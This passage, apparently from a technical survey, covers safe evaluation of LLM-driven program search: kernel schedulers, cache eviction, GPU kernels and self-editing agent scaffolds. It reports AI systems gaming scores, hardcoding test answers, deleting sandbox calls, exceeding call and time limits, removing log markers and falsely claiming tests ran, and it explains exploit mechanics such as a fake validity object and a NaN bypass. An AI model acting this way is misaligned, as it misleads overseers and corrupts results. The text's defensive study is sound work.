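In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked Claude Code to write a simple scheduler without any special tools. One of three attempts succeeded, which took 33 minutes and cost $6. The agent had administrator rights and could have crashed the machine while testing. They then built SchedCP, which takes those rights away. SchedCP passes each scheduler through the kernel's verifier, checks for scheduling faults that the verifier doesn't cover, and tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. It then tries the scheduler on part of the real system and withdraws it if performance drops.

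MorphSched runs a fuller search, in which an LLM varies and combines earlier strategies. Of the 69 attempts Zhang and colleagues counted in a selection of cases, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 ran but missed the performance target, and the system accepted 24. Across 120 combinations of machine, main program and competing work, the final schedulers improved the main program's performance by an average of 26.5 percent over Linux's default. Passing the verifier was apparently easier than meeting the performance target, although the researchers had helped by supplying a fixed project layout and a list of 58 permitted kernel functions.

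The LLM in MorphSched writes two programs, and the eBPF verifier checks only the scheduler that runs in the kernel. The other is a Rust program that runs outside the kernel, loads the scheduler and collects statistics. It needs the privilege to load eBPF, and neither the verifier nor Rust's memory checks stop it from opening files or using the network with its user's rights. PolicySmith avoids this problem by keeping the code outside the kernel fixed. A virtual machine would contain that code whether it was fixed or generated.

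### Anvil: doing without a verifier

Several members of the PolicySmith team later designed a smaller language, Anvil. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM write policies in Anvil, which offers numbers, conditions, mathematical functions and loops with a fixed limit. It has no pointers, arrays or recursion, and a program can't allocate more memory. A simple parser can therefore reject anything unsafe without tracking ranges. The 800-byte example could not arise because an Anvil program never handles an address.

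Useful policies need statistics about the past, such as a moving average. In Vulcan, the LLM can choose from a library of such statistics, but people wrote the code that stores and updates them. The safety of every Anvil program depends on that library being correct, much as a Monty program's safety depends on the functions the host supplies.

The case for guarantees over testing is fairly strong. When the researchers let Claude Code edit a cache simulator freely, one of the ten policies it produced freed the same block of memory twice, and their tests didn't trigger the bug. Such a program could run for months before crashing.

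The smaller language reduced performance only slightly in Vulcan's experiments. For jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, Vulcan's policy saved 1.7 times as much money as one from an unrestricted search with the same budget. In a harder version with several regions to choose from, it saved about 7 percent less. Vulcan's published tests used simulators and programs outside the kernel, so they don't establish that Anvil could replace eBPF in the kernel. A policy that is guaranteed to terminate can also still be slow. For example, four nested loops of 1,000 steps each take a trillion steps to finish.

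### What the verifier doesn't prove

If the verifier and compiler are correct, an accepted eBPF program won't access memory outside its bounds or run forever, but it may still be a bad program. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. In one, a tracing program fills part of a buffer and then sends out all of it. When the recorded command was short, the program leaked values from the unused part that looked like kernel addresses. The verifier permits this for tracing programs with a particular privilege.

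A scheduler can also pass every check while starving some tasks of processor time. Zhang and colleagues found LLMs prone to writing such schedulers, since holding back everything else is an easy way to speed up the program being measured. MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if the background work keeps a required share of its normal speed. In one test with the Redis database, 99th-percentile latency fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds while the competing work kept 89 percent of its speed. sched_ext can also remove a scheduler that leaves tasks waiting too long. Zhang and colleagues say their checks are "not a formal correctness proof" and would want longer tests before using the schedulers in production.

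Congestion control raises the same problem between machines. Senders on a shared link slow down when they detect congestion, so a policy that doesn't slow down can take capacity from the others. PolicySmith's verifier can't detect this, because the effect depends on the network and the other senders' behavior. If each candidate ran alone on the emulated link, the evaluator couldn't detect it either, and a policy that kept the link full would score well whether or not it left capacity for other senders. The paper reports no test with competing traffic.

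*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) measured fairness by running pairs of senders through a shared link, and found large differences between policies. With Astraea, the two senders' windows stayed within about 50 packets of each other, while Sage was slow to settle. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), three senders controlled by an LLM had similar long-term average speeds but diverged widely in the short term, so an evaluator that checked only the averages would have missed these differences.

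A code search could include such a test in the score by running each candidate against a standard policy. A common measure for two senders with speeds *x* and *y* is:

(*x* + *y*)² / (2(*x*² + *y*²))

On PolicySmith's 12-megabit link, an even split of 6 and 6 scores 1, while a split of 11 and 1 scores 0.59. Both splits use the whole link, so they would score the same if only utilisation counted. Even this test covers only the competitors and network conditions that the designer thought to include.

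## Evolved cache policies and GPU kernels: programs that falsify the score

A candidate can stay inside its sandbox and still ruin a search by getting a score it hasn't earned. PolicySmith's evaluator had a mild version of this problem, because it didn't measure whether a congestion policy left capacity for other senders. In the cases below, candidates got high scores while skipping some or all of the task, because the evaluator didn't check a rule that the output had to obey, shared memory or files with the candidate, or left trusted code where the search could edit it.

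### A cache policy that discarded nothing

When an LLM reads a prompt, it stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each token of its reply. For long prompts, this key-value cache can take up more memory than the model. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the data for tokens that seem unimportant.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for eviction policies. Each candidate had one function that scored the tokens and another that returned the positions of those to keep. The evaluator then measured how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information in long texts.

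Four runs of 500 iterations started from the same simple policy. Two of them produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88 percent of the cache. The researchers were suspicious because the model scored only 95.7 with its whole cache. They checked individual tokens and found that both policies kept all of them.

The original selection function ended with this line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
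```

The first part rearranges the list of positions so that the *k* highest-scoring tokens come last, and `[-k:]` selects them. The LLM had dropped `[-k:]`, so for a prompt of 4,096 tokens the function returned the whole list instead of about 490 positions. The change uses only ordinary array operations, so no sandbox would have a reason to block it. The evaluator never compared the length of the returned list with *k*.

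The researchers put the missing piece back and tested both policies again.

| Policy, at 88 percent compression | Reported score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy from the second run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolved policy from the fourth run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, an existing hand-written policy | 69.2 | Not needed |
| FRC, the best policy from the whole project | 84.6 | Not needed |

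Neither repaired policy beat ChunkKV. The drop to 27.0 suggests that the false score had also misdirected the search. If a policy keeps every token, its scoring function doesn't affect the result, so selection can't distinguish good scoring functions from bad ones.

The researchers caught the error because they knew how well the model performed with its whole cache, which set an upper limit on the score. Many searches have no such limit, so an inflated score could be mistaken for a discovery.

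Their revised evaluator checks at every stage that the output contains exactly *k* different positions, all within the prompt, and treats any violation as invalid rather than as a poor result. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) generally prefer to give invalid programs a reduced score, because a failed program may contain a useful idea. That makes sense for a program that crashes, but a ten-point penalty would have left the policies that kept everything at 85.6, still above FRC.

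The exact-length rule doesn't suit FRC and ChunkKV, which keep or discard tokens in blocks of 20, so the number they keep may differ slightly from *k*. For these policies, the evaluator instead requires a list that isn't empty, has no repeats, stays within the prompt and has the same length for every prompt in a batch. A policy that kept everything could satisfy all four rules, so trusted code has to choose the number of blocks, or at least enforce a maximum.

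### A load balancer that ignored 97 percent of the experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Popular experts can overload the GPUs that hold them. A load balancer sets how many copies of each expert there are and which GPUs hold them.

Cheng and colleagues used code search to improve a load balancer. Their evaluator combined a score for the program's speed with a score for balance, which was the average load per GPU divided by the highest load. A perfectly even split scored 1 for balance. One generated program got a high balance score by assigning zero weight to 97 percent of the experts.

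A program can raise its score by leaving out experts. Suppose four experts handle 60, 20, 10 and 10 tokens, and there are two GPUs and no spare copies. The best split is 60 and 40, which scores 50/60, or 0.83. A program that leaves out the busiest expert can put 20 tokens on each GPU and score 1, but the model then lacks the expert that handles most of its tokens.

The researchers corrected this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The search evidently still found real improvements under this rule. The best program they report balanced the load as well as existing methods and ran in 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as a private implementation from a leading AI lab.

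*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses a version of the same task with more rules. For example, every GPU must hold the same number of experts, and the copies must add up to a fixed total. Without that total, a program could put a copy of every expert on every GPU, which would balance the load perfectly but need far too much memory. The evaluator also tests each program on hidden configurations.

Checks like these take almost no computing time, but they are hard to get right. The designer has to write down requirements that a human programmer would take for granted, and the search may find a program that violates one the designer left out.

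### Answers left in memory and in files

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used LLMs and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor. They are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The company claimed that the generated kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

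Outside programmers soon tested the kernels and found that one, which supposedly ran about 150 times as fast as PyTorch, was roughly three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its results.

Reused memory can make a GPU kernel that computes nothing appear both correct and very fast. Suppose an evaluator runs the standard PyTorch operation, copies the correct answer elsewhere for later comparison, and releases the original memory. PyTorch keeps released GPU memory and reuses it for the next request of a suitable size. A candidate that allocates an output array and writes nothing to it may therefore return the evaluator's own answer.

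An evaluator can prevent this by running the candidate before the reference operation, or by filling the memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs. Running the two in separate processes also works, because PyTorch doesn't reuse one process's released memory in another.

Later in 2025, Sakana AI published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. Varied inputs matter because an evaluator can accept a wrong program even when the two share no memory. If a task is to average a million random numbers centred on zero, the answer will usually be within about 0.002 of zero, so a kernel that always returns zero would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

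Files can leak answers more directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents full read and write access to a folder containing a problem, an unfinished solution, test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. On 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code wrote answers into its program in 2.1 percent of cases and OpenAI's Codex did so in 0.7 percent. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once.

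Nine other problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. All three agents cheated more often on these, each in two to four of the nine cases. Some of these tests were practically impossible to pass honestly, so a careless test can encourage the cheating it was meant to detect. Each agent worked alone, without a search to copy successful cheats, but evolved agent scaffolds have also memorised test data, as the next section describes.

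Gabor and colleagues also tried two simple ways of detecting cheating. In one, they kept up to ten test cases per problem out of the folder, so a program that had only memorised the visible answers would probably fail. But three of Claude's solutions used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or had missed an unusual case.

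The second method detected changes to the test files. It also flagged six cases in which Gemini had produced a correct solution and then deleted the test script, apparently just to tidy up. This method can't detect a program that reads the answers without changing the file. Keeping the answers outside the sandbox is better than either method.

### Edits outside the marked region

Poudel and colleagues later ran a longer search of 1,500 iterations. This time they put the selection function outside the region the LLM was meant to edit. They added a comment explaining that the markers protected the program's logic. At iteration 1,073, the best policy scored 90.7 at 83 percent compression, close to FRC's 91.2.

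At iteration 1,264, a new policy scored 95.6. The LLM had again removed `[-k:]`, and OpenEvolve had applied the edit even though it was outside the markers. The false score displaced the real one, and the search didn't keep the better policy. The researchers reported the policy from iteration 1,073 and discarded the later result. An earlier edit in the same run had cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to 5.

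The version of OpenEvolve used in the paper searched the whole file for the text to replace. One passage says the default prompt didn't mention the markers, while another says the prompt told the LLM to edit the marked region. Either way, the software didn't restrict edits to that region.

The proposed repair, about ten lines of code, would make OpenEvolve reject any edit that targets code outside the markers and warn the LLM of this restriction in the prompt. *When Agents Slow Down* uses a similar rule and gives a score of zero for changes outside the permitted lines. An evaluator could also copy only the marked region into a clean version of the program, so that changes elsewhere would have no effect. None of these measures stops code inside the region from replacing a trusted function at runtime.

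Some searches let the LLM rewrite the whole file, which Cheng and colleagues report makes reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot. In one of their examples, a program had to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding their memory. The LLM deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and its program then caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In another, a program had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. After a full rewrite, the program left out some of the data and so appeared to cut costs by 90 percent.

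They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs. Before a full rewrite, they advise removing any code that the LLM has no reason to change. They argue that limited edits couldn't have changed the memory limit, because it could sit outside the marked region. That protection depends on the tool enforcing the markers, which OpenEvolve didn't do in Poudel and colleagues' long run. Their advice is sensible, but the two examples don't establish how much safer limited edits are.

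### Recomputing the score from plain data

In the circle-packing task that Ishibashi and colleagues used, a program places 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1. The circles may not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. The best valid total was about 2.636, but without a check for reward hacking, some programs scored more than ten billion.

Such a score is impossible. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. The sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

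An evaluator that trusts an object supplied by the candidate could easily accept ten billion:

```python
packing = candidate()
if packing.is_valid():
    score = packing.total_radius()
```

The candidate's code defines both methods, so it can return this object:

```python
class Packing:
    def is_valid(self):
        return True

    def total_radius(self):
        return 10_000_000_000
```

This program places no circles. Checking the length of the returned object might not help, because a Python class can also define what `len` returns for its objects.

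A safer evaluator runs the candidate in a separate process and accepts only text containing 26 groups of three numbers, for each circle's position and radius. It then checks the circles and adds up the radii with its own code:

```python
import json
from itertools import combinations
from math import dist

def score(text):
    circles = json.loads(text)
    if len(circles) != 26:
        return None
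    for x, y, r in circles:
        if not (0 < r <= x <= 1 - r and r <= y <= 1 - r):
            return None
    for a, b in combinations(circles, 2):
        if not dist(a[:2], b[:2]) >= a[2] + b[2]:
            return None
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

If this function returns `None` or raises an error, the evaluator should treat the candidate as invalid. It should also limit the length of the text before reading it. The candidate can no longer supply its own methods or alter the scoring function, which runs in another process.

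The checks still need to handle NaN, Python's "not a number" value. Suppose the evaluator rejected a circle only if *x* − *r* was below 0 or *x* + *r* was above 1, with similar tests for *y* and for overlaps. A circle with NaN for both coordinates and a radius of ten billion would pass every test, because these comparisons are all false when they involve NaN. Sending plain text doesn't prevent this, because Python's JSON reader accepts NaN by default. The function above avoids the problem by requiring each condition for a valid circle to be true.

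Rounding errors cause a subtler problem, because they can make circles that touch exactly appear to overlap slightly. A designer may therefore allow a small tolerance. If neighbouring circles may overlap by 0.00001, each radius can grow by half that amount, which adds 0.00013 to the sum of the radii. That is most of the gap of about 0.0002 between AlphaEvolve's published result and the best one in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments. A designer can remove this advantage by shrinking the circles until they fit exactly before adding up the radii.

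Separate scoring adds some time for starting processes and moving data. In Poudel and colleagues' search, a policy uses 17 values for each token. With 4,096 tokens, 32 layers in the model and 4 bytes per value, that is about 9 megabytes per prompt, which is manageable. The evaluator could send this data to the candidate, receive and check the list of positions to keep, and discard the rest of the cache itself.

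Speed is harder to score this way because the output doesn't show how long the program took. If the timer runs in the same process as the GPU kernel, the candidate may be able to tamper with it. The evaluator can measure the time from outside, but the result then includes the time spent starting the program and moving data. Processing many fresh inputs in one run makes that overhead matter less. The inputs have to differ, or a program could save its first answer and return it each time.

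### Restoring fixed parameters at run time

Some tasks need a candidate to change much more than one function. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) let an LLM edit any part of a program that trains a small language model. The goal was to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as quickly as possible using eight GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

A program could reach the target dishonestly by training on the held-back text or redefining the loss. The evaluator therefore restores the training data, test data, test passage length and loss function while the program runs, whatever the LLM has written. It also prevents changes to the masks that stop the model from seeing later tokens or other documents.

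The search produced about 900 programs, and the fastest reached the target in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. The main saving came from storing some large matrices at lower precision. Keeping the loss function fixed didn't prevent this improvement, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it ruled out any better way of calculating the loss. They suggest a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the original. By Rice's theorem, no check can decide this for every program, though a designer could require a proof of equivalence or accept only a limited set of changes.

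Restoring parameters protects only those the designer listed, and it undoes only changes made before the restoration. If the candidate shares a process with the restored values, its code could change them again afterwards, so the evaluator should measure the final loss separately, on a saved copy of the model's weights.

The search also ranked programs by multiplying the average time per training step by the final loss. A program that halved the time per step but raised the loss by half would score 25 percent better, even though it missed the required loss. The researchers reported best times only for programs that reached that loss, but the search could still favour the others as parents.

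### A second agent reads the code

Vesper, the search system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, has a second agent inspect each scored program for reward hacks. This inspection can catch tricks that nobody wrote a rule for. It is especially relevant to Vesper because its agents edit a repository that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code.

Every search had a budget of 40 million tokens, including those used for inspection. The table excludes the searches in which agents could consult a database of past attempts.

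| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Average number of programs | Best valid total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, inspection raised the average number of tokens used per program from 89,600 to 118,800, so the search produced a quarter fewer programs. A search with GPT-5.2-Codex cost about $391 with or without inspection.

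Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Without the database, the best totals were equal with and without inspection. With the database, the inspected searches did slightly worse, at 2.63110 compared with 2.63599. When reporting the searches without inspection, the researchers ignored every total above 3, and on this task that rule worked as well as the second agent. Inspection might be more useful where a false score looks plausible. For example, a program that falsely reported 2.7 would pass the rule and beat every valid result.

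The paper doesn't give an error rate for the inspector, but Gabor and colleagues measured error rates for several LLMs judging finished programs. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. On the nine faulty problems, it had two false alarms and two misses, most of them debatable. These figures are encouraging, but they rest on only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct, and people didn't review every program that the judges passed. The programs also came from ordinary coding sessions rather than a long search, where selection would favour cheats that the inspector misses and a program could include comments written to mislead it.

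The evidence conflicts on whether a better model would reduce the problem. Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger reasoning models, which they expect to respect the marked region more often, but they didn't test this. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, the inspector flagged only programs from the stronger model. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all the models they tested, but among Anthropic's reasoning models the more capable ones cheated less. A designer therefore can't rely on a model upgrade to make up for a missing check.

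Inspection would take less work if it came after the other checks and covered only programs about to become parents. With OpenEvolve's usual settings, most parents are the leading programs on their islands. Inspecting each new leader before it reproduces would therefore stop the most influential false scores from spreading, with a small fraction of the work of reading every program.

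## STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that edit the code that runs them

In the searches described so far, the evaluator starts a sandbox and then runs the candidate inside it. That order can fail when the candidate itself runs other programs. Improvers and agent scaffolds, for example, often have to run code that an LLM has just written. An improver takes a program and a way of scoring it, and returns a better version. An agent scaffold, or harness, is the code around an LLM that handles its prompts and tools.

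If the improver contains the call that starts the sandbox for the programs it tests, the search can delete that call as easily as any other line. Those programs then run without a sandbox, so they don't need to escape one. If the rewritten improver scores well, its descendants inherit the omission and also test every program without a sandbox.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind. Their hand-written seed improver asks an LLM for several new versions of a program, scores them and returns the best. STOP then gives the improver its own source code as the program to improve. An improver's score is its average result on a set of practice tasks:

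û(*I*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the LLM and *n* is the number of tasks. Each task has a starting program *s* and a scoring function *u*. If an improver turns two starting programs into versions that score 60 and 80, its own score is 70. In each round, the current improver tries to write an improver with a higher score, which then takes its place:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

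The LLM stays the same throughout. With GPT-4, the improvers got better over a few rounds at finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. One of them also beat the seed on five other tasks. On a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1 percent, compared with the seed's 21.2 percent. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average results got worse.

STOP also limited how often an improver could call the LLM and the scoring function. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated improvers followed them at first. But those that ignored the limits scored better, so the search selected them. Rewrites also often left out limits that were written in the seed's text, and the stated reason was simplification. At least one improver tried to replace its limited access to the LLM with a version that allowed more calls.

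Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a rewrite omitted the sandbox by having two models rewrite the seed 10,000 times, with and without a warning to leave the sandbox on.

| Model | Sandbox omitted, no warning | Sandbox omitted, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 percent | 0.46 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 percent | 0.17 percent |

The researchers counted these cases by searching the generated text for telltale phrases rather than by running the programs. This method can count harmless matches and miss omissions worded differently. The warning made no statistically significant difference for either model. When the LLM explained the change, it cited efficiency or a similar reason.

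Both models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But even at 0.42 percent, a run of 500 independent rewrites has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one that omits the sandbox.

The evaluator can limit the damage by running the improver in an outer sandbox. Any programs the improver starts are then inside that sandbox too, even if the improver doesn't create an inner one for them. An inner sandbox is still useful for keeping those programs away from the improver's LLM key and network connection.

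### A time limit and a set of markers

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, announced in 2024, used LLMs to write and run machine-learning experiments and draft papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until somebody stopped it. The developers acknowledged using little sandboxing and recommended containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

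Raising the time limit is an ordinary fix for a program that runs out of time, and the limit was in code that the system could edit, so the change doesn't require a sinister explanation. A separate process that stopped the experiment after a fixed time would have made the edit useless.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took more precautions with a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Their system picks a parent from an archive of agents, has it modify its own Python code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The new agent can later modify itself, but the LLM inside it doesn't change. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded each agent's ancestry.

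The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best agents solved 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The agents sometimes falsely reported that they had run tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this and scored the agents with a checker that used special markers in the logs to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The researchers found the change by inspecting the agent's history of edits.

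The isolation couldn't have prevented this, because the agent changed only its own code. Even a checker that an agent can't edit is unreliable if it depends on a log the agent writes. It is safer for trusted code to run the tools and record each use itself.

### A trusted controller

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves scaffolds that protect an agent from malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and documents. The search can change only the scaffold. A trusted controller chooses the parents, calls the LLM, runs the tests, computes the scores and stores the records. For each new scaffold, one LLM agent studies the parent's results and another edits its files.

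The controller checks the complete package before running it. A package can contain at most 128 files and 4 mebibytes of data. The controller rejects links, paths that lead outside the package, and compiled Python code, which a check of the source text would miss. It then makes the package read-only.

The scaffold runs in a separate worker process restricted by Landlock and seccomp. The worker has no keys or network connection, can't start other processes, and can read only its own package and Python's standard library. Containment therefore doesn't depend on detecting harmful code with a filter such as MoMHa's.

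The scaffold still needs an LLM, so it sends each request to the controller, which makes the call and counts it toward a limit of 16 per task. Any calls a new scaffold adds for a planner or a second check of each answer count too. The scaffold has no connection of its own, so it can't get around the limit the way one of STOP's improvers tried to. It also can't run the agent's tools. It requests a tool by name and the benchmark's code runs it, so a false claim in the scaffold's log needn't affect the record.

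The best scaffold reduced successful attacks from 282 to 17 in 560 tests. It completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, compared with 27 for the original. A search for safety alone could easily produce a scaffold that does nothing. One existing defence in the comparison stopped every attack but completed none of the ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore allow a scaffold to become a parent only if it keeps at least 80 percent of the original's successes on each measure of usefulness.

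In this design, the agents that write new scaffolds have fixed scaffolds themselves, so the search never changes the code that makes the improvements. That makes the boundary much easier to enforce, but it may limit progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when agents modified themselves than when a fixed agent made the changes, although that is evidence from only one system.

### Separating reading from writing

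A sandbox has to define what the LLM writing the next version may read, as well as which code it may edit. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different LLMs can improve a simple scaffold used by another, fixed LLM. The LLM being tested can read transcripts, scores and even the expected answers for 160 practice tasks, but it can write only to the scaffold and a scratch area. It cannot reach the scoring code, the task lists or the count of evaluations.

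During a test, the scaffold runs from a read-only copy with an empty workspace and receives the task without the answer or scoring details. This prevents it from opening the answer file, but the evolving agent has already read the answers and could copy them into the scaffold's code. Huang and colleagues scan the code and transcripts for such leaks. They also base the final score on 448 other tasks, which they run only after the agent has finished, so copied answers to the practice tasks wouldn't help.

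GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful of the nine models, raised the final score from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of scaffolds built by people scored 47.5. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Some tasks required web searches, which could turn up the benchmark's published answers, so a scanner checked the output of the scaffold's tools for known signs of those answers. The researchers also used an LLM to audit the complete transcripts, found that one model, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner, and set the affected scores to zero. Although the scanner was in trusted code, it could detect only the patterns its designers had anticipated, like the Python filters.

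Evo-Bench also lets the evolving agent choose which version to submit. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, reached 49.7 on the practice tasks, then added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired some of the damage but submitted a version that scored 45.4. Trusted code could have automatically restored the highest-scoring earlier version. That would help with accidental damage, but it would also restore a version with a false score if that score were the highest.

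### A perfect score that was false

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) encountered such a score in *Harmony Harness*. They evolve scaffolds for agents that write missing sections of code in real software projects. An agent's code has to pass the project's functional tests and withstand an attack on a known weakness. On the 30 tasks used for the search, the original scaffold met both requirements 46.7 percent of the time, while the reported rate for one version of the search was 100 percent.

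The researchers inspected transcripts from the winning scaffold and found that the code it produced wasn't secure. This version of the search had given the LLM the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new scaffold that passed at least as many functional tests as before. Yu and colleagues don't explain exactly how the insecure code passed the security tests. The code may have disabled parts of the program that the attack used but the functional tests didn't, which would leave the weakness open to other attacks.

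The sandbox had worked as designed. Each test ran in a container with no network connection, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit to the scaffold. When the researchers removed the container and the automatic restoration in a separate experiment, the agent edited the scoring program, and the search again reported 100 percent. Protecting the scoring files prevents this kind of false score but not the earlier kind.

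The researchers therefore base their main claims on tasks the search never used. On 30 tasks with familiar types of crash, their best scaffold met both requirements 86.7 percent of the time, versus 50.0 percent for the original. On 30 tasks with unfamiliar types, the figures were 66.7 and 36.7 percent.

They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same problem. Its security score rose by 20 percentage points on the search tasks but didn't improve on the unfamiliar types. Some of its agents had built-in assumptions about the memory errors in the search tasks, such as that every bug was an attempt to write outside a block of memory. Like some of Dyachenko's puzzle programs, those agents had fitted the examples too closely without tampering with anything.

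Harmony Harness has a weaker defence for the self-tests inside each scaffold. The search can edit these tests, and the easiest way to pass is to delete a failing one, so a separate check requires each new version to keep every named test condition from its parent. This prevents simple deletion, but it doesn't ensure that the conditions still test anything useful.

### What a candidate can learn by reading

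All three 2026 designs put a candidate's limits in code that the candidate can't write. This rule would have kept the AI Scientist's time limit in force and prevented STOP's improvers from removing their outermost sandbox. To deal with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers, the rule also has to cover the records that the scorer uses. Instructions are a poor substitute, since STOP's warning had no measurable benefit and the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers despite an explicit instruction not to. Harmony Harness instead reverts any edit to files outside the permitted directories, regardless of the prompt.

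The rule wouldn't have prevented the false score that Yu and colleagues found with their protections in place, because getting that score only required learning what the tests rewarded. A candidate that can read the scorer's code can look for requirements that the scorer doesn't check, and one that can read the expected answers can copy them. Logs can reveal the same information more slowly.

Suppose there are 160 practice questions with yes-or-no answers, and the first candidate answers yes to all of them. If the log shows which answers were correct, the next candidate can get every question right. If the evaluator returns only the total, there are 161 possible results, so each evaluation provides at most log₂ 161 ≈ 7.3 bits of information. If the answers have no pattern, finding all of them with certainty takes at least 22 evaluations. Limiting the number of evaluations therefore helps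 protect the answers, as long as the candidate can't change the limit.

Returning only a total score would also make honest improvement harder, because the LLM couldn't see what went wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, the original scaffold scored 43.3 percent on unseen tasks, and scaffolds evolved with feedback from real test runs scored 58.3 percent. A search without that feedback lowered the score to 35.0 percent. The searches also edited the scaffold in different ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. A reasonable compromise is to provide detailed results for practice tasks and keep other tasks for a final test.

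| Design | What the LLM writing the next version can read | Tasks kept for a final test |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution Under Fire | Code, scores and transcripts | None |
| Evo-Bench | Code, scores, transcripts and expected answers | 448 |
| Harmony Harness | Code, scores and examples of failures | 60 in the experiment above |

Evolution Under Fire reports its results on the same 560 attack tests that guided the search, so the improvement may be partly specific to those attacks. The winning scaffold also worked well with a different LLM, but that comparison used the same attacks. Wang and colleagues checked the scaffolds for benchmark names and copied attack text, which can catch literal copying but not a more general fit to the tests.

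Holding back tasks for a final test works only if their results don't influence the search. If a designer runs ten searches and publishes the one that does best on the final test, the designer has used that test to help choose the winner and needs fresh tasks to measure how good the winner is.

Logs can also contain instructions. In Evolution Under Fire, the agents that write the next scaffold read transcripts of the attacks that scaffolds have to resist, so an attack could influence the LLM writing the defence. A candidate could also try to influence that LLM by printing instructions in its output.

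Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by removing text that looks like a key or password and telling the agents to treat transcripts as untrusted. The agents can search and read the records but can't change them, use a command line, or access the network. If an attack still led them to write an unsafe scaffold, the controller would run it under the usual restrictions. But a weakness introduced this way could still cause harm once someone deploys the winning scaffold.
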